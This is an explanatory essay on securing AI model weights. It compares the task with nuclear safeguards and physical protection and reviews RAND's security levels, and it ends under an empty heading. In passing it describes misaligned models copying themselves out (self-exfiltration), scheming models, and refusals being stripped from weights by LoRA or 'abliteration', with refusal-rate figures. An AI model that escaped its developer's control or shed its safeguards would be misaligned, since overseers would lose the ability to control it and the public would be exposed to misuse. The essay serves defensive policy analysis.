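# Protecting AI model weights: a measure against diversion, a safety measure, or both

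## What model weights are and what it means to protect them

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code to run them, make up a trained AI model. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic produces them by training the model on very large amounts of text and other data, then stores them in one or more files. Anyone with a complete copy can run the model. Weight security covers the measures that keep people and programs from copying, altering or using the weights without authorization.

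Theft is the obvious risk with model weights, but there are two others. The company or state that rightfully holds the weights could secretly use them for something it had agreed not to do. And a misaligned model, one that pursues ends its developer did not intend, might try to copy itself out. Computer security specialists have long experience with thieves, nuclear inspectors have long experience with holders who might cheat, and AI safety researchers study models that misbehave. So it is not obvious who should protect the weights, who should write the standard, or who should check that a developer meets it.

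All of this applies only to weights that a developer intends to keep closed. Many developers publish their weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight", and there is then no point in guarding any particular copy. The American research organisation RAND (2024) therefore left published models out of its study of weight security, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

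### An expensive file that is cheap to copy

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them step by step until the outputs improve.

The size of the file depends on how many weights there are and how precisely the developer stores each one. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Transferring it over a connection that carries one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. RAND estimated the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to be in the range of terabytes, and considered this an advantage for the defender, who has a better chance of noticing or blocking such a large transfer. The model's architecture, the plan of how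 its parts connect, is so much smaller that an engineer can memorize it and leave with it.

RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost for leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind the model, and needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND priced that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the training cost of GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 prices and the ratio will have changed, but the gap is so wide that its exact size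 hardly matters.

Copying also leaves the original where it was. A developer who counts its files the morning after a theft will find them all there.

### What a thief leaves behind

The developer of a closed model uses several deployment safeguards to limit misuse. The developer checks the account behind each request and may already have banned it. One filter screens the request before it reaches the model, and another screens the answer. The developer also logs the exchange, and staff or monitoring programs check the logs for signs of abuse. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Nearly all of these safeguards are separate software on the developer's servers, and a copy of the weights includes none of that software.

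Bengio and colleagues also argue that a thief does not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push a company to deploy its models carefully. The developer cannot repair a stolen copy, so any flaw it later finds and fixes will remain in the thief's version. Meanwhile, the thief can search the copy for weaknesses at leisure and unobserved, and try them on the original.

Refusal training is the exception, because it changes the weights, so a stolen copy includes it. But it does not hold for long against someone who can edit the file. Researchers showed this in experiments in 2023, and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) later described how an attacker could cheaply remove the refusals with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of extra numbers on top of the original weights and leaves the model's general ability intact. No safety training then available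 withstood it. The paper also pointed out that a leaked copy is permanent, so a defence built into the weights has to survive every removal method invented later, as well as those that exist at the time of the theft.

In November 2026 an intruder at Prime Intellect, a company that runs models for customers, replaced its copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, with an "abliterated" version. Abliteration usually needs no further training. The editor finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and alters the weights to suppress it. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) reports the results of the company's own tests on three standard sets of harmful requests.

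| Test | Requests | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

Scores on two tests of ability, one in graduate-level science, did not change. Customers received answers from the altered model for a little over two days. The intruder stole nothing and did not need to edit the weights, since the altered version was already on the internet. The case still belongs under weight security because someone without authority changed which weights were running. It is also a direct measurement of how much protection refusal training gives once an outsider controls the file.

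Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is a safeguard that survives theft fairly well, because it leaves less for a thief to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. They also note that OpenAI, before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, retrained them for harmful purposes as a test and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. These findings are somewhat reassuring for a modest model, but much less so for one whose dangerous skills are closely related to the skills its customers pay for, such as finding flaws in software.

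Theft therefore damages more than the developer's business. Developers increasingly support deployment decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. In one kind, the developer argues that its controls would prevent disaster even if the model were scheming against it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that this argument depends on the controls always being on. It fails if somebody steals the weights and runs them elsewhere without the controls, so weight security is one of its premises. The paper calls weight security necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, because a model can still do harm on the developer's own systems.

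### Four ways to lose control

Every specialist would call it a security problem if an outsider broke in and copied the file. Bengio and colleagues list attackers from amateur hackers up to nation-states, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how ready the US government is for AI-related threats, built one of its scenarios around the theft of weights from an American developer. A company probably can't defend itself against nation-states alone. It lacks access to governments' classified intelligence about who is attacking and how, and some of the necessary work, such as securing the supply of hardware, would take years.

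An employee can also copy the file. This is still theft and still a security problem, but it falls to specialists in insider threats and requires different defences. A firewall does not stop someone whose job requires access. Reducing the number of people who can read the whole file helps more. RAND thought this practical for weights, because most people who work with a model need its answers rather than its weights, so a developer can make them use an interface that resists copying. The same approach does not work for the architecture, because many researchers and engineers have to know it.

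Secret misuse by the holder is a different problem, because the weights never leave the holder's systems. Suppose a developer assures a regulator that it will keep an untested model switched off, then quietly uses it for its own research. Security measures can't prevent this, because the developer controls them and employs the security staff. In the nuclear field, the equivalent act is called diversion, which strictly means a state's secret use of declared material for a forbidden purpose. Applied to weights, it means the holder's secret use of them beyond what it agreed to. Under this definition, diversion can't occur where nobody has agreed on what the holder may do. Catching it requires a written limit and someone outside the company to check compliance, which a security department doesn't provide.

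Finally, the model might copy its own weights to a place outside its developer's control, or get a person or another program to do it. This is called self-exfiltration, and specialists disagree about whether it belongs under safety or security. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control in their chapter on malfunctions, next to unreliable software, and discuss weight theft about fifty pages later, in a box attached to the section on open-weight models. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, treat the model as another attacker. They asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank the most useful work in AI security. Studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it came fifth for cost-effectiveness, and provable barriers against acts such as "unauthorized exfiltration" came ninth for importance. The paper discloses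 that several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services, so they benefit from a broad definition of security.

Their classification is still reasonable. Safety research covers why a model would try to leave, which is a question about its training, but security teams routinely manage the permissions, network limits and logs that determine whether it could. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* had already grouped "human and AI insiders" among the adversaries that a developer's security must match. A cap on outgoing data slows hackers, disloyal engineers and misaligned models. It does nothing about diversion, and the ranking by Gekker and colleagues reflects that gap. Among their ten most important items, the closest to addressing diversion are audits of company security and a tamper-resistant hardware module against "theft or misuse".

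### The record of thefts

The public record on theft by outsiders and employees is thin. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, although intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email.

That finding is slightly at odds with RAND's statement in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. RAND was referring to a Meta language model that leaked in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. The difference is mostly one of wording. Meta's weights appeared online while the company was sharing them with approved researchers, and Mistral traced its leak to an employee of a customer with early access. Neither developer reported a break-in. Both had shared their weights on terms that someone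 then violated.

An empty list offers little reassurance, because a victim may never notice that a copy was made, and one that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, who are the least likely to get caught.

The nearest thing to a confirmed theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that helps more than 10,000 business customers run and adapt models. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the first, a known criminal group took billing information and secrets, the digital keys that let users and programs into a system. In the second, an intruder came in through an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development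 machines. Fireworks confirmed on November 9 that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). A Chinese account, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), is more specific and lists a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data the attackers accessed.

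It is less clear whether the attackers kept copies, since "affected" and "accessed" don't necessarily mean copied. They may not have been after the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access keys and resell the use of other people's models, leaving the victims with the bill. The models were also unfinished and belonged to customers. It is fair to count this as a probable small theft of weights, but it is much less serious than the loss of a finished model by one of the leading developers, and no such loss has been publicly confirmed.

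## Nuclear material: three kinds of protection and who is responsible for each

Few thefts of AI model weights are known, so people who write about protecting weights often turn to the example of plutonium and enriched uranium, which governments have guarded for about eighty years. In that field, the common phrase "protection against diversion" has two meanings. In the strict sense used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear programmes, a government diverts the material. US regulations use the phrase "theft or diversion" for cases where a person, perhaps an employee, removes material from a site without permission. Safety regulators handle accidents, which are a separate problem.

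| | Meant to stop | Who provides it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A state that secretly uses its own material for weapons | The state keeps accounts and admits inspectors | IAEA inspectors |
| Physical protection | Thieves and saboteurs, including insiders | The state and the site's operator | The national regulator, plus foreign reviewers if the state invites them |
| Nuclear safety | Accidents | The operator, under national law | The national regulator |

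### Safeguards: checking the state itself

Most states have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, never to build nuclear weapons, and each signs an agreement that lets the IAEA check the promise. Von Knebel's *Case Study* counts about 178 states with "comprehensive" agreements, under which inspection covers all nuclear material in peaceful use. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular items. The five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers make "voluntary offers", in which they list some facilities and the IAEA chooses among them. Two of the five are the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, so a similar system for model weights would start in two countries where the nuclear system is weakest.

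The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* explains that, under a comprehensive agreement, removing material from peaceful activities counts as diversion even if it is "for purposes unknown". A state that cannot explain where its material went has therefore broken the agreement, even if inspectors find no bomb. A similar rule for weights would put a developer in breach if it could not account for a copy, whether or not anyone could show misuse.

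IAEA inspectors compare a site's records with the nuclear material it holds, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to make early discovery likely enough to deter a government from building a weapon. They don't guard the material, and they can't stop a government that has decided to build a weapon. If they find a violation, von Knebel notes, the IAEA has very limited powers of its own and must turn to bodies such as the UN Security Council for sanctions.

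How early inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on two numbers. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. "Conversion time" is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspections need to be more frequent where the conversion time is short.

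Weights have almost no conversion time. A thief with suitable machines could run the model the day the transfer finished, so even weekly inspections would come too late. Safeguards for weights might still deter a holder who feared exposure, but they would give other governments very little time to react.

A state may also leave nuclear work out of its declarations. Until the early 1990s, inspectors mostly checked whether what a government declared was correct. Iraq had not declared its weapons work, yet von Knebel writes that it was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990. The discovery of undeclared programmes led the IAEA to check whether declarations were complete as well, and in 1997 to adopt a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 120 states have signed an Additional Protocol, but signing is voluntary.

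Iran is a current example of what happens when inspectors lose access. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA's last estimate of the country's most sensitive uranium was 440.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. That uranium is enriched to about 60 percent, so it contains some 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA can't establish where the uranium is now. Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that since the bombing, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025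 and that no inspector has seen.

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. It has also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and, according to Liechtenstein, stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. An inspector of model weights would face the same concern about confidentiality, because the inspector would need to know where every copy is and how the developer protects it, and a thief would pay well for that information.

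### The plutonium balance, and why it fails for a file

The basic tool of safeguards is material accountancy. An inspector takes the opening stock of a site, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is there at the end of the period. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

At a site that handles sealed items, such as fuel assemblies, the answer should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. A plant that handles powders and liquids almost never gets zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the pipes.

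A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel might start the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receive 1,000 and ship 950, so its records would show 250 left. If the staff measure 246, four kilograms are unaccounted for. That is half a significant quantity, but it is well within the normal error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent when a plant of this kind closes its balance, which is a standard deviation of 10 kilograms on 1,000 kilograms of throughput.

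A gap of eight kilograms in the material balance could be measurement error, but it is also what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, enough for a bomb. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, a loss has to be about 33 kilograms, or 3.3 standard deviations, for them to catch it 19 times out of 20. That is roughly four significant quantities. Closing the balance more often helps detect a single large removal, because less material passes through between closings. It helps less against what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, in which the state takes a little at a time. Inspectors use seals and cameras partly to cover losses that are too small for material accounting to detect.

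Suppose a developer has three registered copies of its weights and makes a fourth for a new data centre, so its records list four. During the year, somebody copies the file and leaves with the copy.

| | Plutonium (kg) | Weights, no theft (copies) | Weights, one copy stolen (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | 3 | 3 |
| Receipts | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Shipments | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Closing stock | 246 | 4 | 4 |
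| Unaccounted for | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Plutonium accountancy has trouble with small losses but detects large ones. Accountancy for weights would miss even the theft of a complete copy, because the original file stays in place. The two columns would still match and the balance would be zero, just as if nothing had been stolen.

Counting copies can still reveal a theft if the thief leaves the extra copy on the developer's own machines for a while. A search of those machines would then find five files where the records list four, giving a balance of minus one. So a developer should focus more on searching for unregistered copies than on checking that the registered ones are still there. This is the same problem of completeness that arises with uranium, but it is harder with files because a copy can sit on any large disk under any name.

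Keys are better to count than weights. If the developer encrypts the weights, a copied file is useless without the key, and the key can be stored in a hardware module built so that nobody can read it out. Because the module is a physical object, an inspector can number it, seal it and point a camera at it, and a balance of zero is again evidence that nothing has been diverted. However, the chips have to work with decrypted weights when the model runs, so an attacker who gets into the running system may not need the key.

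Access events can also go into a balance, which takes the number of times a person or program reads the full file and subtracts the approved reads. Any remainder needs explaining. This works against an intruder, but not against an employee whose reads are all approved, and it depends on a log that nobody has falsified. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, tampering with cameras and putting dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones. Falsifying a log is easier than building a dummy fuel assembly. If the developer itself is the suspect, someone else has to keep the log.

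Measuring the data that leaves the site comes closest to the plutonium calculation because it also has a measurement error. Suppose a data centre sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day. At around four bytes of text per token, that is 400 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte file equals five days of output. If the operator can match 99 percent of outgoing data to a customer's request, 4 gigabytes a day remain unexplained, and a thief who hid the file in that remainder would need 500 days. Storing each weight less precisely could shrink the file to a quarter of its size and the time to 125 days, which still gives the defender a good chance. These figures only hold if the network is the only way out and the thief can't disguise the weights as ordinary answers. Measuring network traffic can't detect someone carrying out a disk, so guards have to prevent that.

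None of these counts would reveal that a holder had kept every copy in place but used one for something forbidden. The nuclear equivalent is called misuse. The IAEA's example is a government that puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, turns it into plutonium and takes it out again, all without moving the reactor. To detect misuse of a model, an inspector would need records of what the model worked on and how much computing power it used. Developers would be far less willing to share those records than a count of files.

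### Physical protection: every state guards its own

Guarding the material is a separate job under separate treaties. Nilsson (2025), who ran the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, describes the division in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*. Non-proliferation deals with states that might build weapons, and nuclear security deals with criminals and terrorists. The IAEA verifies compliance with non-proliferation commitments, so it can insist on weighing a country's plutonium. Its role in nuclear security is to provide services to states that ask for them, so it has no right to test the fence around that plutonium.

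States adopted the main treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in 1979. It required them to protect material only during international transport, and for decades no treaty obliged a government to protect material it kept at home. A 2005 Amendment added that obligation but did not enter into force until May 2016. The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* counts 165 parties to the Convention and 138 to the Amendment, and calls the two the only legally binding international commitments in this area.

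The obligations on states are rather general. According to the European Commission's (2006) summary of the Amendment, a party must set up a protection regime, pass laws, name an authority to carry them out and apply twelve "fundamental principles". These include basing protection on an assessment of the threat, matching its strength to the danger, building it in several layers and keeping sensitive details secret. Nilsson points out that the principles apply only as far as is "reasonable and practicable", and that the main responsibility for implementing them lies with the company or agency that holds the licence. In the treaty text published by the UK government, responsibility for the whole regime "rests entirely with that State".

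The practical detail is in INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, an IAEA document from 2011. States may ignore this guidance unless they want something from a country that requires them to follow it. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, an Australian government paper on an earlier version, explains that some supply agreements between two countries make the guidance binding for the material supplied. A US export rule, reproduced on FindLaw, requires countries that receive US nuclear exports to protect them at least as well as Rev.5 recommends. This is a useful precedent for AI because it shows how voluntary guidance can become binding without a new treaty.

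The nuclear system also shows the danger of revising standards too slowly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) reports that the IAEA has only now begun to revise its recommendations for the first time since 2011. In the meantime, cheap drones have become a threat to nuclear sites, and in 2019 hackers attacked the Kudankulam plant in India. A standard for concrete walls can last fifteen years because walls age slowly, but a standard for protecting weights would probably be out of date in two.

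### Deciding how strong the guard should be

A guard force can't prepare for every possible attacker, so each state writes a design basis threat, an official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. It typically covers how many people might attack, what weapons and tools they might carry, and how much inside help they might have. Intelligence services, police and regulators contribute information, and the details usually stay secret. The operator designs its barriers, alarms and patrols against that description. RAND's security levels for AI developers also start from a description of the attacker.

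A design basis threat also sets the limit of the operator's duty. US rules do not require a power company to build its reactor to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. That is a job for the armed forces. This division is harder to apply to model weights, because foreign intelligence services are among the likeliest thieves and would probably come through the network, which the armed forces don't guard. Either the company's design basis threat includes them, or the government takes over part of the defence. The division is becoming harder to maintain even in the nuclear field, where NTI argues that, after wartime attacks on nuclear plants, planners can no longer think only about terrorists.

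The required level of protection also depends on the material, which the Convention divides into three categories according to how attractive it would be to someone making an explosive. For unirradiated plutonium, Category I, which requires the strictest protection, starts at two kilograms, a quarter of the amount that inspectors treat as a significant quantity. Category II covers amounts below two kilograms and above 500 grams, and Category III covers amounts from 500 grams down to 15 grams.

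A developer could similarly sort its models by what they can do and give the most dangerous the strongest protection. These categories would be less stable than those for nuclear material. Two kilograms of plutonium will still be in Category I next year, but a model can suddenly move up a category if someone finds a way to make it more capable, such as connecting it to better tools. The developer would therefore have to retest models it had already sorted.

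Insiders are the hardest threat to protect against. NTI writes that nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage with known details involved an insider. An insider has a pass and colleagues' trust, knows the alarms, and can take months to prepare. In 2014 somebody sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they learned that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of two-person and three-person rules, under which nobody may be alone with critical equipment.

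NTI considers Rev.5's coverage of insider threats inadequate and wants every state to require a formal, regularly reviewed programme to counter them. More than two dozen countries have endorsed a separate, similar commitment. Countering insiders is probably the nuclear practice that transfers best to model weights. Requiring two people to approve any export of the full file takes little effort, and the ease of copying the file doesn't weaken this rule, because they must give approval before a copy is made.

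Outside checks on physical protection are voluntary. A state may invite a team of foreign experts, organised by the IAEA through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service, to compare its laws and sites with the guidance. NTI counts more than 100 such missions since 1996, over half of them after 2011. The visits are a good way to learn from other countries but much less useful for exposing a government that neglects physical protection, since it can choose not to invite a team.

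### Safety, and one regulator for both

Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their effects, whatever the cause. Safety, too, is a national responsibility. Nilsson lists four international conventions on the safety of power plants, the handling of spent fuel and waste, early warning of accidents, and help after them. The IAEA's detailed safety standards, like its security guidance, are voluntary for states.

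States adopted the conventions on early warning and assistance in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and the early warning convention entered into force a month later. The Amendment on physical protection took eleven years to go from adoption to entry into force. Nilsson explains that both 1986 conventions also cover attacks, because radiation crosses borders in the same way whether its release was accidental or deliberate. A similar rule would be sensible for weights. A developer that loses control of a dangerous model should have to warn others at once, without first establishing whether a hacker, an employee or the model itself was responsible.

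In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors for both safety and security. An applicant must show that the plant will adequately protect public health and will not endanger the country's defence and security. The licensing file contains both the plant's security plan and the analysis of pipe breaks and power failures, and NRC inspectors check compliance with both.

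They check security partly by staging attacks. At least once every three years, a trained team acts as intruders at each nuclear power plant, using laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and tries to reach the systems that keep the reactor core from melting. If the team gets through, the operator has to fix the weakness. The plant knows the date in advance, which makes the exercise easier to defend against than a real attack, but it still tests whether the defence works, not just whether the paperwork is in order. Physical protection at a reactor is a safety measure because sabotage of the kind the team simulates could cause an accident and release radiation.

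Safety and security can also conflict. A locked steel door delays an attacker, but also a worker who has to reach a valve during a fire. Vehicle searches can delay fire crews, and a new fence can block an escape route. The NRC therefore requires reactor operators to consider safety before they change security arrangements, and security before they change the plant. A single regulator still faces this conflict, but it has to weigh both sides and can't hand the problem to another agency.

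AI developers face a similar trade-off between security and safety. Researchers who study a model's internal workings to find out whether it is deceptive need access to its weights or to detailed records of its calculations. Outside evaluators would like similar access. Each additional person with access is another possible insider threat, so a security team left to itself would refuse most requests. The developer could then have very well-guarded weights but only a vague idea of what the model was inclined to do. Someone has to make that trade-off openly, and a regulator that looked only at security would push every developer to restrict access.

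### How far the comparison holds

The case for treating weights like fissile material often starts from their position in the production chain. In *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Arguello calls them the "fissile core" of AI. She argues that most work on AI safety tries to prevent unintended failures and neglects people who mean harm. Because publishing weights gives such people a working system that nobody can switch off, she argues that governments should protect weights as they protect fissile material and not let developers publish them.

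The comparison has some merit, because a thief who steals plutonium or enriched uranium skips the hardest step in making a bomb, just as a thief who steals weights skips the training. But Arguello mainly objects to publishing weights, which has no nuclear counterpart because plutonium can't be posted on a website. A government that accepted her argument would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and the comparison with fissile material doesn't help it decide.

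Some prominent industry leaders have compared AI with nuclear technology more broadly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the IAEA as a model for an international AI institution, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for a regulatory agency on its scale. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers (2025), responds to them. Its first argument is that nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important military use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in nearly every trade and is not itself a weapon. Rules designed to restrict a weapon would therefore restrict those other uses of AI too.

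This objection is strong against limiting who may have AI but weak against guarding a model's weights. A developer can secure its weights and still sell the model's answers to anyone, and securing them doesn't interfere with any legitimate use.

The commentary also argues that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium. The closest equivalent is computing power, and smugglers have moved many advanced chips into China despite export controls. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and technical knowledge spreads without limit. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere.

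A developer can keep the weights of a closed model to itself, but it can't stop a competitor from training an equally capable model or publishing one. Weight security therefore only delays wider access to the capability, and the length of the delay depends on the size of the developer's lead. If an equally capable model will be free to download in six months, even perfect security protects the public for only six months. That may be well worth having if people use the time to fix the software flaws that the model can find, but it is much less protection than the nuclear regime is meant to provide.

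Finally, the AI Frontiers commentary says that nuclear weapons have all-or-nothing value, since even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, while an AI system's value depends on how well it performs. It allows for one exception, a future superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting advantage, but regards the idea as unproven. A defender of the comparison can answer that nuclear protection is already graded into three categories, and that models of varying danger need a similar scale.

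A harder objection to answer is that weights lose value much faster than nuclear material. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and a bomb design from 1945 would still destroy a city, but a thief today would have little reason to steal GPT-4. The protection of weights, unlike that of plutonium, can therefore relax with age, but it should do so carefully. An aging stolen model keeps its capabilities and loses only its advantage over the models available to everyone. If it has a dangerous skill that defenders have not caught up with, it may remain a problem for years.

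Controls on chips would limit large-scale use of a stolen model, but they wouldn't stop a small group that needs only one good answer. A thief who steals weights still needs machines to run them, just as a thief who steals plutonium still needs a workshop and people who can build a weapon. But one copy of a two-terabyte model fits in the fast memory of one or two modern AI servers, which a criminal group could buy or rent. Running a hundred thousand copies at once, for a campaign of cyberattacks or a research programme, takes a large data centre, and few organisations other than governments and big companies have one to spare.

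Plutonium does not act, a difference from AI models that gets little attention from either camp. It can leak or catch fire, but it doesn't try to escape, and the nuclear rules treat only people as adversaries. Arguello puts unintended failures under safety and malicious people under security. A model that copies itself out has no obvious place in this division, because no malicious person is involved and the event isn't much like an equipment failure either.

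The rules for nuclear insiders are the closest match, and many of them also apply to AI models. Security teams already manage permissions and logs, and a developer can also require a second approval for any serious action. Background checks and watchful colleagues work because people have histories and habits that others can read. For a model, the developer has to rely on testing instead. The two-person rule also needs some care, because it depends on two people seldom turning bad at the same time and in the same way. If one AI agent approves another's actions and both run on the same weights, the second approval may not be an independent check.

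## The RAND security levels and the SL5 draft standard

A developer that wants to protect its weights has to decide which attackers to prepare for, much as a nuclear site does with its design basis threat. In 2024 RAND described five classes of attacker and worked out what a developer would need to stop each one. The resulting security levels run from SL1 to SL5, and a group of security specialists has since drafted a standard for SL5. Both documents deal mainly with theft. It is less obvious how they would apply to a model that tries to escape or a company that misuses its own model.

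### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine groups. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery and taking over the building by military force. The researchers included a method if they found a real attack that used it or, for a few newer or secret methods, if enough experts vouched for it. Some of the tools are cheap. One $180 USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

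Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation against an ordinary technology company. RAND put each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

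The attacker descriptions below come from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study that reprints the original definitions.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of one operation | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption where practical |
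| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, a record of all copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
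| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, mathematically verified hardware, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't read. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is designed to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is designed to stop. SL4 is therefore meant for a company that is one of many targets, and SL5 for a company that is among a state's highest priorities.

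A misaligned model doesn't fit any of these classes. RAND limited its study to theft, copying and imitation of weights, and measured attackers in people, time and money. It put insiders at SL3 partly because an employee with access usually has far less hacking skill than a professional team. A capable model could have both the access and the skill. By May 2025, someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers. A developer that treats the model as a potential insider therefore can't assume that SL3 is enough.

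RAND offered the levels as guidance for security teams, not as a complete standard, and did not say which level any particular model needs. No inspector certifies that a company has reached a level, so a company that claims to be at SL3 has usually assessed itself.

### Where developers stand, and whether the top level is possible

Developers don't publish their security levels. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were well below. Thiergart is well placed to judge, as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and governments. But the estimate was a personal impression and is now a year and a half old. The Task Force aims to make SL5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029,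 so that a company could switch it on within six months of deciding to.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The sceptics have a good argument, at least for a model in use. Unlike an unused file, which can be kept in a vault, a working model has to exist in decrypted form on many chips, take in text from outside and send answers back, and each of these gives an attacker somewhere to start. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that ordinary products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Even its SL5 measures exempt "production use", when a model serves customers, from network isolation. Many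 national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

Companies may also adopt weaker measures and call them SL5, because isolation and control over suppliers are expensive and managers may find them impractical.

However, RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, which is a weaker claim than "state-proof". Weights also lose value within a few years, so a defence that forces a state to spend several years and a billion dollars may achieve its purpose even if it eventually fails. The objection is much stronger against anyone who treats SL5 as a guarantee, for example in a safety case that assumes nobody will ever run the model without its controls.

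### What the SL5 draft requires

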